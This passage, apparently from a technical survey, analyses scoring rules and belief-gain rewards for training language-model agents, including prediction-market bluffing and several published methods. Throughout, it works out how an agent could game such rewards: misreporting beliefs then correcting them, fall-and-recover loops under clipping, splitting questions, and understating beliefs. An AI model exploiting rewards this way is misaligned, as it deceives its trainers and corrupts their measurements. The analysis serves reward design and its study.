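If A waits for B and reports once, honestly, it expects a reward of 0.1920. If A reports honestly both before and after B, it expects only 0.1012, because its first report pulls B towards A's honest estimate. The example shows that bluffing can increase A's expected reward, but not that it usually does. It probably makes bluffing look easier than it is, because B changes its estimate by 0.1 in response to a lean of 0.01, and A learns nothing from B's opinion.

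### When a bluff pays against a careful trader

B's mistake in the example is a crude way of updating. Suppose instead that B uses Bayes' rule and takes A's first report q at face value. B also has a private clue b, which has probability P(b | y) when the answer is y. If the clue is independent of what A knows once the answer is given, B reports

p_2(y) = q(y) P(b | y) / Z(b), where Z(b) = Σ q(i) P(b | i).

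Under the log score, the parts of A's total that depend on its first report are S(q, y) − S(p_2, y), which equal

log q(y) − log p_2(y) = log Z(b) − log P(b | y).

A's first report affects only Z(b), the probability that q implies for B's clue. So log Z(b) is a log score for predicting the clue, and its average is highest when q is honest. A can work out b from p_2 whether or not q is honest, so its own final estimate is the same. A therefore gains nothing on average by bluffing here, even though B trusts it completely.

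Suppose two answers are equally likely, A has a clue that is right 90% of the time, and B has one that is right 70% of the time. If A reports honestly, it expects to gain 0.53 bits. If A reports 0.1 instead of 0.9 and corrects B afterwards, it expects to lose 2.00 bits on the false report and gain 2.23 on the correction, for a total of 0.22 (each figure is rounded separately).

The argument fails if the meaning of B's clue depends on what A knows. For example, suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up. A can see the left switch and B the right one. Each gives "on" a probability of ½, so honest reports reveal nothing. Now suppose B expects A to report 0.51 if the left switch is up and 0.49 if it is down. The left switch is down, but A reports 0.51. B then draws the wrong conclusion about the lamp, and if B gives the truth a probability of only 0.01, A can gain more than 6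 bits by correcting it. The bluff lowers A's expected score by only about 0.0003 bits. If B understood A's incentives, it wouldn't trust the signal, and the two might never combine what they know.

*Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan, 2012) gives an election version of the lamp example. One trader knows whether a candidate will win the Iowa caucus, and another knows whether winning there leads to victory or defeat in the election. Together they could predict the election, but separately each puts the candidate's chance of winning it at ½. Ostrovsky proved that, with unlimited rounds of trading, strategic traders always reach an estimate that reflects their combined information only if the market question is separable. Separability rules out situations in which the traders are uncertain but agree on the expected value whatever each of them privately knows. Adding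 a second market on the caucus result solves the problem here, because the first trader can then earn money by revealing that result.

Buying information can help too. In *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) let traders pay for extra signals before every report. They prove that if the market's security pays a different amount in every possible state of the world and signals are cheap enough, the estimate converges to the truth whatever the traders knew initially. They also cite Dimitrov and Sami (2008) and Chen and co-authors (2010), who examined how the relationship between traders' private signals affects how their information is combined.

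Traders may also hold back what they know. Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu (2021), in *Timely Information from Prediction Markets*, summarize earlier work as showing that traders delay when their information is complementary, meaning that each piece is more useful alongside the others, and rush when one piece can substitute for another. In their example, an event has a prior probability of 0.02, and each trader has an independent signal that is right 80% of the time. They use the quadratic score. The table gives the average reward for each honest report, with the log score added for comparison:

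| Report | Quadratic score | Log score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0017 | 0.0234 |
| Second | 0.0041 | 0.0221 |
| Third | 0.0062 | 0.0194 |

A trader would rather go third than first under the quadratic score, whereas going first is best under the log score. The log-score result holds in general for signals that are independent given the answer, because a signal adds no more mutual information on average when it comes later than when it comes earlier. This is another reason to prefer the log score when several language-model agents share one estimate and have separate evidence of this kind.

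### Strategy-proof markets

Ghoneim and Williamson list three conditions under which the standard market is truthful:

- traders report in a fixed order
- each trader reports once and has no other influence on the rest
- each trader expects that taking account of others' information won't lower its payoff

They then change the payments so that honest reporting no longer depends on these conditions. To stop traders from waiting for a better moment, the operator uses each trader's report to calculate which past estimate in the market would have given it the highest expected payoff, and pays it as if it had reported right after that estimate. An honest trader therefore gets the starting point it would have chosen from that history. To stop bluffing, the operator asks every trader for two estimates, a private one formed before hearing from anyone else and a final one. It pays each trader only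 for the final estimate, scored against another trader's private estimate, which a bluff can't have influenced.

These changes are expensive because the payments no longer telescope. With n traders, the operator's worst loss is n times the largest possible difference between two scores. For the log score, that loss has no limit unless the operator bans very small probabilities.

The second change also makes traders indifferent again. A trader's private estimate affects only what others are paid, so the trader has no reason to state it honestly. The last variant, meant to work without any of the three conditions, does reward private estimates, but it also rewards misreporting. Once the outcome is known, it pays the trader for either the private or the final estimate, whichever earns more. A proper score encourages honesty when a trader is paid for a single report, but not when the better of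 two is chosen afterward. Suppose everyone else's private estimate is ½. A trader who also believes ½ and reports it both times earns nothing. The same trader could earn 0.99 bits, whatever the outcome, by reporting 0.99 as one estimate and 0.01 as the other.

Unlike a market operator, a trainer of cooperating agents can simply give every agent the same reward, the improvement in the shared belief over the whole episode, S_T − S_0. No agent then gains by damaging the estimate and repairing it. But an agent that contributes nothing gets as much reward as the others, which is the credit problem that separate rewards are meant to solve. The trainer can instead credit each message only with the change it causes itself. A bluff is then credited with the loss it causes, and the message that corrects it is credited with the later gain.

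### Language models that share facts

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of separate credit without relying on stated beliefs. Two to four agents have to choose the best of four options from a table of ratings. Each agent sees only some of the ratings and can share them or ask for others. A program tracks what each agent has been told and calculates how probable the correct option is given that information. The score of the shared information is the sum of the logs of these probabilities across agents. The credit for a message is the improvement it causes in the listeners' part of the sum, multiplied by 0.7 because messages don't always arrive.

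For example, a rating that raises the probability of the correct option from ¼ to ½ for each of two listeners is worth 2 bits before that adjustment. If the agents already know the rating, repeating it is worth nothing and incurs a penalty of 0.01.

An agent could still invent a rating that happens to point to the right option. Chen and colleagues therefore give a positive reward only if the rating is true and the speaker had seen it or heard it from someone else. They also deduct a fixed 0.04 for an invented rating, and deduct more if it lowers the listeners' probabilities.

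They have a separate rule for agents that correct themselves. Suppose a false rating lowers one listener's probability for the correct option from ¼ to 1/16, and the speaker then gives the true rating, which raises it to ½. Leaving out the 0.7 and the small fixed charges:

| Speaker's conduct | Reward for the false rating | Reward for the true rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth at once | | 1 | 1 |
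| Misleads, then corrects (plain improvements) | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Misleads, then corrects (their rule) | −2 | 1 | −1 |

When the reward is the plain improvement in score, the gain from correcting a false rating cancels the loss from giving it, so the speaker is indifferent between giving a false rating and an honest one. Chen and colleagues instead measure the correction against what the listener would have believed without the speaker's earlier error, so the speaker never recovers the loss. The same method would work for a single agent that states its beliefs only if the trainer could tell an honest change of mind from the correction of a false report, which is easy with ratings in a table but hard with beliefs.

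For a question, by contrast, Chen and colleagues reward the agent when it asks. They calculate how much a truthful answer would improve the team's probabilities, adjust that for the chance that the other agent will speak again, and cap the reward at 2 bits. The asker states no belief before or after the reply, so it has none to misreport, and it loses nothing if the reply never comes.

The trained models also did better on seven collaboration tasks that weren't part of the training. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average score rose from 50.4 to 54.9, compared with 52.0 when only the team's final result earned a reward. On one of these tasks, agents disclosed 74.3% of their private facts instead of 68.5%. The comparison covers the whole reward design, so it doesn't show how much the rule about corrections contributed. The method needs an environment that can check every fact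 and calculate the probabilities, which Chen and colleagues call the main obstacle to using it on open-ended tasks.

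## Clipping and rescaling the improvements

A false report between questions cancels out only if every improvement counts in full and with the same weight. Trainers of language models often alter the improvements because a raw log score can change so much in one turn that it outweighs the reward for the final answer. They may set negative improvements to zero, cap large ones, or subtract an average and divide by a standard deviation. The rewards then no longer add up to S_T − S_0, and the difference can reward an agent for lowering its score or for asking too many or too few questions.

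### Setting negative improvements to zero

Suppose the log score of the agent's belief goes −2, −4, −2, −4, −2. The four improvements are −2, 2, −2 and 2, which add up to zero, as they should for an agent that ends where it began. If the trainer sets the negative ones to zero, which is called clipping, the agent earns 4 bits. In general,

Σ max(r_t, 0) = S_T − S_0 + the sum of all the falls,

because clipping adds back whatever each fall took away. An agent that maximizes this sum does best by losing ground whenever it can recover it later.

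The reward for Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent, which Ng and colleagues also discuss, had the same flaw. It rewarded riding toward the goal but didn't penalize riding away, so the agent rode in circles. Clipping brings the flaw back by removing the penalty for a drop in score.

An agent that states its beliefs can run the loop by reporting a false belief and then retracting it. With a token-based readout, the agent would first have to add text that makes the true answer look less likely, for example by asking a question that invites a misleading reply. It would then have to ask another question that clears up the confusion.

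Noise in the readout produces the same surplus without any such behaviour. Suppose each readout is half a bit too high or half a bit too low, at random. A useless question then changes the readout by +1, 0 or −1 bits with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. The average change is zero, but clipping the negative changes to zero raises it to a quarter of a bit. Twenty useless questions therefore earn 5 bits on average, more than the 2 bits earned by finding the animal in the four-animal game.

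Clipping also makes the log score improper. Suppose an agent previously gave each of two answers probability ½ and now believes the first with probability 0.8. If it reports a probability q of at least ½ for the first answer, it earns log₂(2q) when that answer is right. When the second is right, its score falls, but clipping sets the reward to zero. The expected reward is therefore 0.8 log₂(2q), which rises from 0.54 bits for an honest report to 0.8 bits for a claim of certainty. Without clipping, the expected reward would be 0.28 bits for the honest report and minus infinity for the claim of certainty. A trainer who uses stated beliefs therefore has a strong reason not to clip.

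### Crediting each turn separately

Whether training reinforces the loop depends on which rewards count towards each turn. If the score falls from −2 to −4 and then recovers to −2, the clipped rewards are 0 and 2. A method that credits each turn with its own reward and all later ones gives 2 bits of credit to the turn that caused the fall. A turn that left the score unchanged would have got nothing, so training makes the fall more frequent.

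If the method credits each turn only with its own reward, the turn that lowers the score gets 0 and the turn that recovers it gets 2. The reward for the recovery no longer reinforces the earlier turn, so the agent has no incentive to lower its score in one turn to earn more in the next.

Even after clipping, comparing rollouts with each other can discourage questions that lower the score. Suppose four rollouts improve by 2, 1, 0 and −2 bits at the same turn. The clipped rewards are 2, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.75, so the useless question and the harmful one are both 0.75 below average. Training makes both less frequent, but no longer penalizes the harmful one more. If no rollout improves at that turn, all the clipped rewards are zero and the comparison gives no signal.

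When each turn is credited separately, a preparatory question, such as the one about the first switch in the lamp example, earns no reward for the gains it makes possible later. If other rollouts gained something at that turn, training makes the switch question less likely. A trainer can restore part of the credit by adding the outcome reward to every turn, so that the first question is also rewarded when the game ends in success.

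Another weakness of comparing rollouts turn by turn is that a good early question makes the later questions in the same rollout look worse than those in other rollouts. A rollout that has already narrowed the candidates to two animals can gain at most 1 bit, while one that still has four can gain 2. The difference adds noise, but it doesn't discourage good early questions, because the credit for one turn ignores what happens in later turns.

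### ΔBelief-RL

Auzina and colleagues presented their method, ΔBelief-RL, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It combines clipping with separate credit. The score S_t is the log-probability of the true word after the prompt "Is the secret", and the reward for turn t is

r_t = outcome reward + λ max(S_t − S_(t−1), 0) − penalties,

where λ is the weight of the belief reward. The outcome reward is 2 if the agent eventually names the word and 0 otherwise, and every turn receives it. The penalties are 0.05 for each turn, 1 for a repeated question and 5 for an invalid one. The trainer then subtracts the group's average reward at that turn, divides by the standard deviation, and credits the words of the turn with the result.

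Before training, Auzina and colleagues tested the signal by using it to choose questions. At every turn, a model drafted eight questions, the simulated user answered each one, and they kept the question with the largest improvement. Success rates rose for all three model sizes they tried. A real player couldn't use this procedure, since it requires knowing the secret word, but the higher success rates show that questions with large measured gains help to find it.

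The training experiments used models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They all first learned to imitate successful games played by Gemini 2.0 Flash, a larger model. The comparison method, StarPO, credits every word in a game with the game's total reward.

| Success rate on Twenty Questions | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 9.97% | 13.34% |
| One reward for the whole game (StarPO) | 16.54% | 24.36% |
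| ΔBelief-RL | 24.80% | 33.72% |

Two other tables in the same paper give 35.65% for the larger model. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has about 670 billion parameters, found the word in 14.35% of games without special training.

The success rate counts words found, so inflated belief gains alone could not produce these results. The improvement also held when the test changed. When DeepSeek-V3.2 answered the questions instead of the model used in training, the 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded in 37.64% of games, compared with 16.48% after imitation training alone. On tasks outside the training set, it beat StarPO by 11 percentage points at diagnosing customers' problems and by 28.5 points at solving murder mysteries.

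Clipping worked better than leaving the improvements alone. Auzina and colleagues compared five versions:

- the raw improvement
- the improvement squashed into the range from −1 to 1
- an improvement measured against a lagging copy of the model
- the improvement clipped at zero
- the improvement clipped at zero and then rescaled to a fixed range

Clipping at zero gave the steadiest training and the highest success rate, and adding rescaling did slightly worse. The paper attributes the benefit of clipping to the size of the raw improvements, which ranged from about −22 to 24. At a weight of 0.1, a single bad turn could subtract 2.2 from the reward, more than winning the game adds.

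This doesn't show that a trainer should ignore falls in the score, because clipping also removed the extreme negative values. None of the five versions tried raising very small probabilities to a fixed minimum before scoring, which would also remove those values. The sum would still telescope, because each improvement would still be the difference between two scores.

A weight of 0.1 on the belief reward gave the best results and 0.05 also trained stably, but training collapsed at 0.5 or more. At 0.5, a rise of 4 in the log-probability adds as much reward as winning the game, while at 0.1 it takes a rise of 20. The collapse is consistent with the belief reward overwhelming the outcome reward, but we can't tell from it whether the agents had found a way to exploit the belief reward.

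In theory, the loop increases total reward even at a weight of 0.1. If an agent lets its log-probability fall by 10 and then regains it, it gains 1 from the clipped rewards and loses 0.10 for the two turns. But in the experiments, games became shorter and repeated questions became rarer during training, and both changes happened faster than with StarPO.

There are good reasons why the loop didn't appear. Separate credit removes the incentive for it, the repetition penalty would cancel the gain in this example if the agent repeated a question, and the per-turn penalty outweighs the gain from small loops. These penalties also complicate the comparison with StarPO. Both methods used them, but ΔBelief-RL applies the repetition penalty directly to the repeated question, whereas StarPO spreads it over every word in the game. The faster fall in repetition may therefore come from where the penalty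 is applied and not from the belief reward. Auzina and colleagues found that, of the signals they added to stabilize training, the constant per-turn penalty had the largest effect.

The belief readouts also suggest that the smaller model's gain was not inflated. After training with ΔBelief-RL, the 4-billion-parameter agent's log-probability for the secret rose faster over the turns than StarPO's did. For the 1.7-billion-parameter agent there was no visible difference, although its success rate was 8 percentage points higher than StarPO's. The smaller agent therefore played better without a larger measured improvement in belief, whereas an inflated gain would show the reverse.

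### Capping large improvements

The conversations in this table all gain 2 bits in total, but through different sequences of improvements. The last column applies the hyperbolic tangent, which Auzina and colleagues used to squash improvements into the range from −1 to 1.

| Improvements (bits) | Plain sum | Clipped at zero | Capped at 1 | Squashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.52 |
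| −2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.08 |

Capping the reward for each improvement gives an agent more total reward if it gains the same knowledge in small steps. An agent that could learn everything from one excellent question then does better by asking two mediocre ones. Squashing the improvements has the same effect. It also limits the penalty for a large drop in score, so the agent gains reward by letting its score fall suddenly and then raising it slowly.

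Zhang and colleagues use a cap in DialogGRPO, their method for training assistants to ask about missing details. They count hidden facts instead of scoring a belief. A question that reveals k new facts earns

α min(k, δ_max),

where α is a weight and δ_max is the cap. Facts stay known once the user has revealed them, so there are no falls to clip, and without the cap the rewards would add up to α times the number of facts revealed. Zhang and colleagues added the cap so that one very productive question wouldn't dominate the comparison with other questions at the same point in the conversation.

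With a cap of 2, a question that reveals four facts earns 2α, while two questions that reveal two facts each earn 4α together. DialogGRPO avoids this incentive to split questions because it never adds up the capped rewards over a conversation. Before training, a separate model proposes several questions at each point and a simulated user answers them, producing a map of possible conversations. Each question is then worth its own capped gain plus a lookahead value. Zhang and colleagues compute the lookahead value by sampling continuations of the conversation and averaging the quality of the final answer, minus a penalty per question. This average doesn't include later capped gains, so splitting a question earns nothing extra and incurs another penalty.

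The lookahead value also rewards preparatory questions. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, the assistant still recovered almost as many facts per question (0.84 instead of 0.87 on the vaguest requests), but answer quality, a measure that penalizes both missing facts and unsupported assumptions, fell from 0.67 to 0.60. Removing the capped gain had a larger effect on facts recovered per question, which fell from 0.76 to 0.68 on requests that left out only the user's goal. Answer quality on those requests fell from 0.64 to 0.60. This test removed the whole gain reward, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the cap.

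The complete method taught the model to ask questions mainly when requests were vague. After training with DialogGRPO, Qwen3.5-27B asked a question in response to 91.2% of the vaguest requests, up from 2.0%, but only 5.2% of requests that were already complete. A prompt that encouraged questions raised the two rates to 47.2% and 42.8%.

### One average for all the questions

Many methods collect the improvements from every question in a group of rollouts, subtract their mean μ and divide by their standard deviation σ. If a rollout asks n questions, its normalized rewards add up to

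(S_n − S_0 − nμ)/σ.

The intermediate scores still cancel, but the number of questions now matters. Each question costs μ/σ if the average improvement is positive, and earns |μ|/σ if it is negative. Suppose σ is 1 and two rollouts both gain 2 bits, one with two questions and the other with two further questions that teach it nothing:

| Average improvement μ | Total with two questions | Total with four questions |
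|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 3 | 4 |

The average can be negative if the agent trusts unreliable replies too much or if irrelevant documents distract it. Adding useless questions then raises the total, so training will lengthen conversations that are already going badly.

Subtracting a positive average gain discourages wasted questions, but it can also discourage useful ones. Suppose the first question in every rollout gains 3 bits, the second 2 and the third 1. The average is 2, so the third question counts as −1 even though it helps. If the agent stops asking it, the average rises to 2.5 and the second question counts as −0.5. With the normalized gains alone, this process can continue until one question is left. An outcome reward counteracts this when the dropped questions are needed for a correct answer.

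To avoid this side effect, a trainer can subtract the group's average total improvement (the mean of S_T − S_0) instead of the average improvement per question. This subtracts the same amount from every rollout, however many questions it asked. Dividing all the gains by one shared σ preserves their relative sizes but changes how much they count relative to the outcome reward.

### IGPO

*Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, ICLR 2026) applies this kind of normalization to agents that answer questions with a search engine. In its method, IGPO, the score is the average log-probability per token that the model being trained gives to the correct answer. To measure it, they insert a short sentence saying that there is now enough information, followed by the correct answer in the model's usual format. The reward for each search is the change in this score.

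Running a separate pass through the model for every readout would take a lot of compute, so Wang and colleagues get all the scores in one pass. They attach several copies of the answer to the end of the finished conversation and let each copy draw only on the text up to a particular turn. A training step takes less than 0.02% longer than with GRPO.

They normalize the gains across all searches in a group of 16 rollouts, and normalize the outcome rewards separately. They then credit each turn with its own reward and all later ones. The method allows discounting, but the experiments used γ = 1. If a rollout makes T searches before it answers, the credit for search t is

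(S_T − S_(t−1) − (T − t + 1)μ)/σ + the normalized outcome reward.

The scores between S_(t−1) and S_T cancel, so lowering one of them doesn't increase the total reward. An early search that helps only later is also rewarded for the later gain. Each search still carries a penalty or bonus of μ/σ. As with TIPS, there is no closing term, so the final belief score becomes part of the objective.

The experiments compared three rewards on seven question-answering datasets. F1 here measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one.

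| Average F1 | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Gains only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

DeepResearcher, the best earlier search agent in the comparison, scored 53.9. The 7-billion-parameter model improved most over GRPO on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions need several facts. Its F1 there rose from 57.7 to 72.1, while on TriviaQA it rose only from 77.0 to 80.6.

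Wang and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to groups in which every rollout gives the same answer. If all 16 rollouts are wrong, their outcome rewards are identical and subtracting the average leaves no training signal, but the gains from individual searches still differ. A weak model produces such all-wrong groups more often, which is consistent with the smaller model's larger improvement.

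They also tried measuring gains as changes in probability instead of log-probability, and normalizing them together with outcome rewards. With both choices, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 58.7. Normalizing the two rewards separately raised this to 59.4, and also switching to log-probabilities raised it to 60.2. Under joint normalization, the outcome rewards enter the average that the trainer subtracts from each search's reward, so searches earn less reward when the model answers correctly more often.

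The model trained on gains alone did slightly better than the one trained on outcomes alone, which supports the claim that raising the measured gain also improved the answers in these two models. Wang and colleagues go further and conclude that their reward is not subject to reward hacking, but accuracy alone can't show whether the measured gain grew faster than the answers improved. The design does offer some protection against this, because intermediate scores cancel and all rollouts for a question start from the same readout of the bare question.

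In a further test, Wang and colleagues took questions that both IGPO and GRPO had answered perfectly, removed the final answers, and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to infer them from the remaining reasoning. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Gemini succeeded on 92.0% of the IGPO transcripts and 89.0% of the GRPO ones. For the smaller model, the figures were 94.6% and 91.2%. So IGPO's higher scores probably reflect information that another reader can use. However, a model can raise both its own readout and Gemini's success rate by writing its guess into the reasoning, which makes the transcript clearer without adding evidence.

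IGPO did worse than GRPO on about 3.6% of test questions. One cause was ambiguous training questions such as "Who is the author of Childhood?", which has several correct answers. If a search makes the model favour a valid answer that isn't the listed one, the score falls and the method penalizes the search. An outcome reward has the same fault, but IGPO's reward applies at every turn.

Wang and colleagues also argue theoretically that larger gains limit the information lost during reasoning, and that losing less information reduces a lower bound on the error rate. In their proof, they assume the link between gains and information loss. The error rate also doesn't necessarily fall when the bound does, so the argument makes the method plausible but doesn't guarantee better answers.

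### A separate standard deviation for each turn

The algebra changes if the trainer uses a different mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t for each turn. The normalized rewards then add up to

S_T/σ_T − S_0/σ_1 + Σ (1/σ_t − 1/σ_(t+1)) S_t − Σ μ_t/σ_t,

where the first sum runs over the turns before the last. The score after turn t no longer cancels. Its weight is 1/σ_t − 1/σ_(t+1), which is negative if the improvements vary less at the next turn than at this one. An agent that maximizes the sum then gains by understating its belief after turn t.

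In the animal game, let the standard deviations be 2 for the first question and 1 for the second, so that the weight on the middle score is ½ − 1 = −½. The means don't depend on what this agent reports if the group is large, so the table leaves them out. The dog is the answer:

| Report after the first reply | Improvements (bits) | Sum after dividing by σ_t |
|---|---|---|
| ½ dog, ½ cat (honest) | 1, 1 | 1.5 |
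| ⅛ dog, ⅞ cat | −1, 3 | 2.5 |

The agent doesn't know that the answer is the dog, and the same report would slightly reduce the total if the answer were the cat. On average, the false report gains 0.30 bits, half its misreporting loss of 0.60 bits. If the standard deviations were swapped, the weight would be positive, and honest reporting would be strictly best under a strictly proper score.

Dividing by a small standard deviation also magnifies noise. Late in a game, when the answer is already clear in most rollouts, the improvements at a turn may all be close to zero. The division can then make a meaningless change in the readout count as much as a question that halved the possibilities.

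The incentive to understate appears only when a method normalizes each turn's reward with a separate standard deviation and then adds the normalized rewards over later turns. ΔBelief-RL uses separate standard deviations but doesn't add over later turns, so the negative weight never enters the credit for a turn. IGPO adds over later turns but uses one standard deviation for all of them.

### A²TGPO

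*A²TGPO* both clips and rescales the improvements. It still rewards each search by the change in the model's probability of the correct answer, without the logarithm, but compares each search only with searches at the same turn of other rollouts for the same question. It does this because the first search usually brings the largest gain, since the model has no evidence before it. A single average for all turns would therefore make first searches look good and later ones look bad, whatever their quality.

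Comparing rollouts turn by turn is better justified early in a conversation than late. The measured similarity between the contexts of different rollouts was 0.86 at the first turn but only 0.42 at the fifth, so a late search may be compared with searches that started from very different evidence. If only one rollout reaches a given turn, A²TGPO sets its gain for that turn to zero.

For each search, the method sums the normalized gains from that search onwards, divides the sum by √n, where n is the number of gains in it, and adds the normalized outcome reward. If the gains are roughly independent, the spread of their sum grows roughly as √n, so the division keeps early and late turns on a similar scale. Without discounting, the weight on an intermediate score becomes (1/σ_t − 1/σ_(t+1))/√n, which is smaller in magnitude than before but has the same sign.

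Dividing by √n also changes the value of extra searches. Suppose a rollout ends after one search with a normalized gain of −2, so its credit is −2. Three more searches with average gains, which count as zero, would leave the sum at −2 but raise n to 4, improving the credit to −1. If the first search had a gain of +2, the same three searches would cut the credit from 2 to 1. The division therefore creates an incentive to continue with average searches when the sum is negative and to stop when it is positive.

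Neither incentive means that trained agents will behave this way. A²TGPO reads the belief from token probabilities, so an agent can't understate it in a word, and the outcome reward favours searches that lead to correct answers. The reported results measure accuracy, and they improved:

| Qwen3-4B, questions that need several facts | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.02 |
| IGPO | 44.88 |
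| IGPO with normalization by turn | 46.27 |
| The same, with division by √n | 46.71 |
| The same, with adaptive update limits (A²TGPO) | 48.06 |

The last step of A²TGPO adjusts clipping and leaves the rewards unchanged. Clipping, which methods such as GRPO use, limits how far one training update can change the probability of a piece of text. A²TGPO widens this limit for searches with above-average gains and narrows it for the rest, so a search with an inflated gain would get a larger update as well as more credit. The adjustment accounts for 1.35 of the 2.04 percentage points by which the full method beats GRPO, so the changes to normalization explain only about a third of the lead.

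In the table, IGPO with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 beat GRPO by only 0.24 points on questions that need several facts and 0.28 on simpler ones, whereas Wang and colleagues found an average gain of 8.3 points in F1 with a similar model. Wang and colleagues let their agents search Google and gave credit for partial matches, while the A²TGPO experiments used a local search engine and counted only exact matches. A²TGPO also describes IGPO as normalizing gains and outcome rewards together, which the version presented at ICLR does not do. Normalizing them together lowered the score by only 0.7 points in the tests by Wang and colleagues, so that difference alone is unlikely to explain the gap. How much IGPO helps probably depends heavily on the search environment.

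## Choosing whose belief is scored

Every calculation so far takes the scores S_t as given, but the trainer has to choose whose probabilities to score. The obvious choice is the model being trained, since the trainer wants to know what it has learned, but its probabilities change both with training and with the text it writes. A lagged copy, a frozen reference model and a separate program that calculates the probabilities are harder for the agent to influence, but their probabilities may not reflect the information the agent can use.

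| Whose belief | What the agent can influence | Extra cost | How well the score reflects what the agent can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | The readout, through its weights and its text | Small, since the model is already loaded | Most directly, if the readout resembles the way the agent normally answers |
| A lagged copy | The text, and the weights after a delay | Memory for a second model | Nearly as well, if the lag is short |
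| A frozen reference model | Only the text that the trainer shows it | Memory for a second model, unless training already uses one | Less well as the agent's abilities change |
| An exact or separate calculator | Only which replies arrive, through its questions | Building the calculator, which few tasks allow | Poorly, if the agent can't interpret the evidence |

### Reading the belief from the model being trained

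IGPO, ΔBelief-RL and *TreeHCA* all score the belief of the model they train, but *TreeHCA* uses the score to direct training rather than as a reward. Its score is the average log-probability that the model assigns to each token of the correct answer. *TreeHCA* returns to the turns that lowered this score most and tries several alternatives to each. It picks one alternative at random, favouring those that raise the score, and continues the conversation from there to the end.

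This selection makes high-scoring alternatives too common, so TreeHCA gives them less weight when computing credit for the turn they branch from. If one branch raised the score by 1 nat (about 1.44 bits) and another lowered it by 1 nat, their weights are 0.12 and 0.88. The final answers determine whether the credit is positive or negative. An inflated score can therefore steer training away from a turn worth revisiting, but it earns no reward.

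With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, TreeHCA answered 44.9% of questions exactly right across seven datasets, compared with 43.6% for IGPO. It is less clear that answer likelihood is the best way to choose where to branch. On HotpotQA, whose questions need several facts, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 51.76% when training used answer likelihood to choose branch points and 51.17% when it branched where the model was most uncertain. Each figure comes from one run, and three runs of the full method on that dataset had a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

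### When the scorer changes during training

If the model being trained supplies the potential, every update changes it, whereas the original shaping theorem assumes a fixed potential. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee survives if the trainer records each potential when the agent enters a state and subtracts that same number when the agent leaves. The added reward is

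F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent entered s and s′. The later potentials then cancel as before, which leaves −Φ(s_0, t_0). The potential of a state can be completely different on the next visit. The proof covers endless episodes, so a conversation that ends still needs the closing term.

Devlin and Kudenko tested this with potentials that never settle. An agent had to learn a maze's shortest route, which takes 41 steps. Each time the agent entered a square, that square got a new random potential between 0 and 50. In a second version, the random potentials tended to be higher further from the goal. The agent learned the 41-step route in both versions, though more slowly than without shaping. Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial Q-values fails here, because no initial value can account for later changes in the potential.

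The guarantee is weaker when several agents learn at once. Shaping still preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. But it can change which equilibrium the agents reach.

A trainer loses the cancellation by scoring the two ends of one step with different versions of the model. Suppose that in the animal game, the new version wastes less probability on irrelevant words, so it scores half a bit higher than the old one at every point:

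| Point in the game | Old version (bits) | New version (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any question | −2.5 | −2 |
| After "Is it a mammal?" (yes) | −1.5 | −1 |
| After "Does it bark?" (yes) | −0.5 | 0 |

Either version alone measures a gain of 2 bits. If the old version scores the start of each step and the new one scores the end, each question earns 1.5 bits and the total is 3. In general, the total is

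S_T(new) − S_0(old) + Σ (S_t(new) − S_t(old)), where t runs from 1 to T − 1.

The residue grows with the number of questions, so 20 useless questions would earn 10 bits.

Now suppose the trainer switches versions before the last readout but reuses the recorded scores, −2.5, −1.5 and 0. The rewards are 1 and 1.5, which add up to 2.5, the last score minus the first. The middle score cancels, but the switch still contributes half a bit of the total. It's simplest to score each conversation with one version and switch only between conversations. TreeHCA holds its model fixed during each round of data collection, and the lagged teacher in TIPS also works if the trainer replaces it between conversations.

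Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) deliberately use different versions of the model in *RLP*, which trains a language model to write a short thought before it predicts the next token of an ordinary text. The reward is the token's log-probability under the current model with the thought, minus its log-probability under a lagged copy without the thought. After each update, the copy keeps 99.9% of its old weights and takes 0.1% from the current model, so it reflects weights that are on average about 1,000 updates old. Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that a frozen copy would fall too far behind the current model, while a copy without lag would shrink the reward towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies.

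A useless thought can therefore earn a positive reward just because the model has improved. The algorithm removes this error by sampling several thoughts for the same token and subtracting their average reward, which cancels the lagged score because it is the same for all of them. As written, the algorithm would make the same updates with a frozen copy or with no baseline at all, so its benefits must come from something other than the lagged baseline. After this training, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 36.0 on a set of mathematics and science tests, compared with 30.9 after ordinary further pretraining on the same text.

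In a conversation, subtracting the average removes the lagged score only for the first question. Later questions follow conversations that differ between rollouts, so their lagged scores differ too.

### How the starting belief can fall without a false statement

An agent that states its beliefs can lower its starting score by lying. With a token-based readout, the score can fall without any statement, because the readout depends on the model's weights. Let θ be the weights. The average total improvement is the average of S_T(θ) − S_0(θ), and changing θ affects it in two ways. It changes which text the agent writes, and it changes the scores that the model gives to the same text. The second effect contributes

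the average of ∇S_T(θ) − ∇S_0(θ),

where ∇ is the gradient, the direction in weight space that raises a quantity fastest. The minus sign means that training would push the starting score down.

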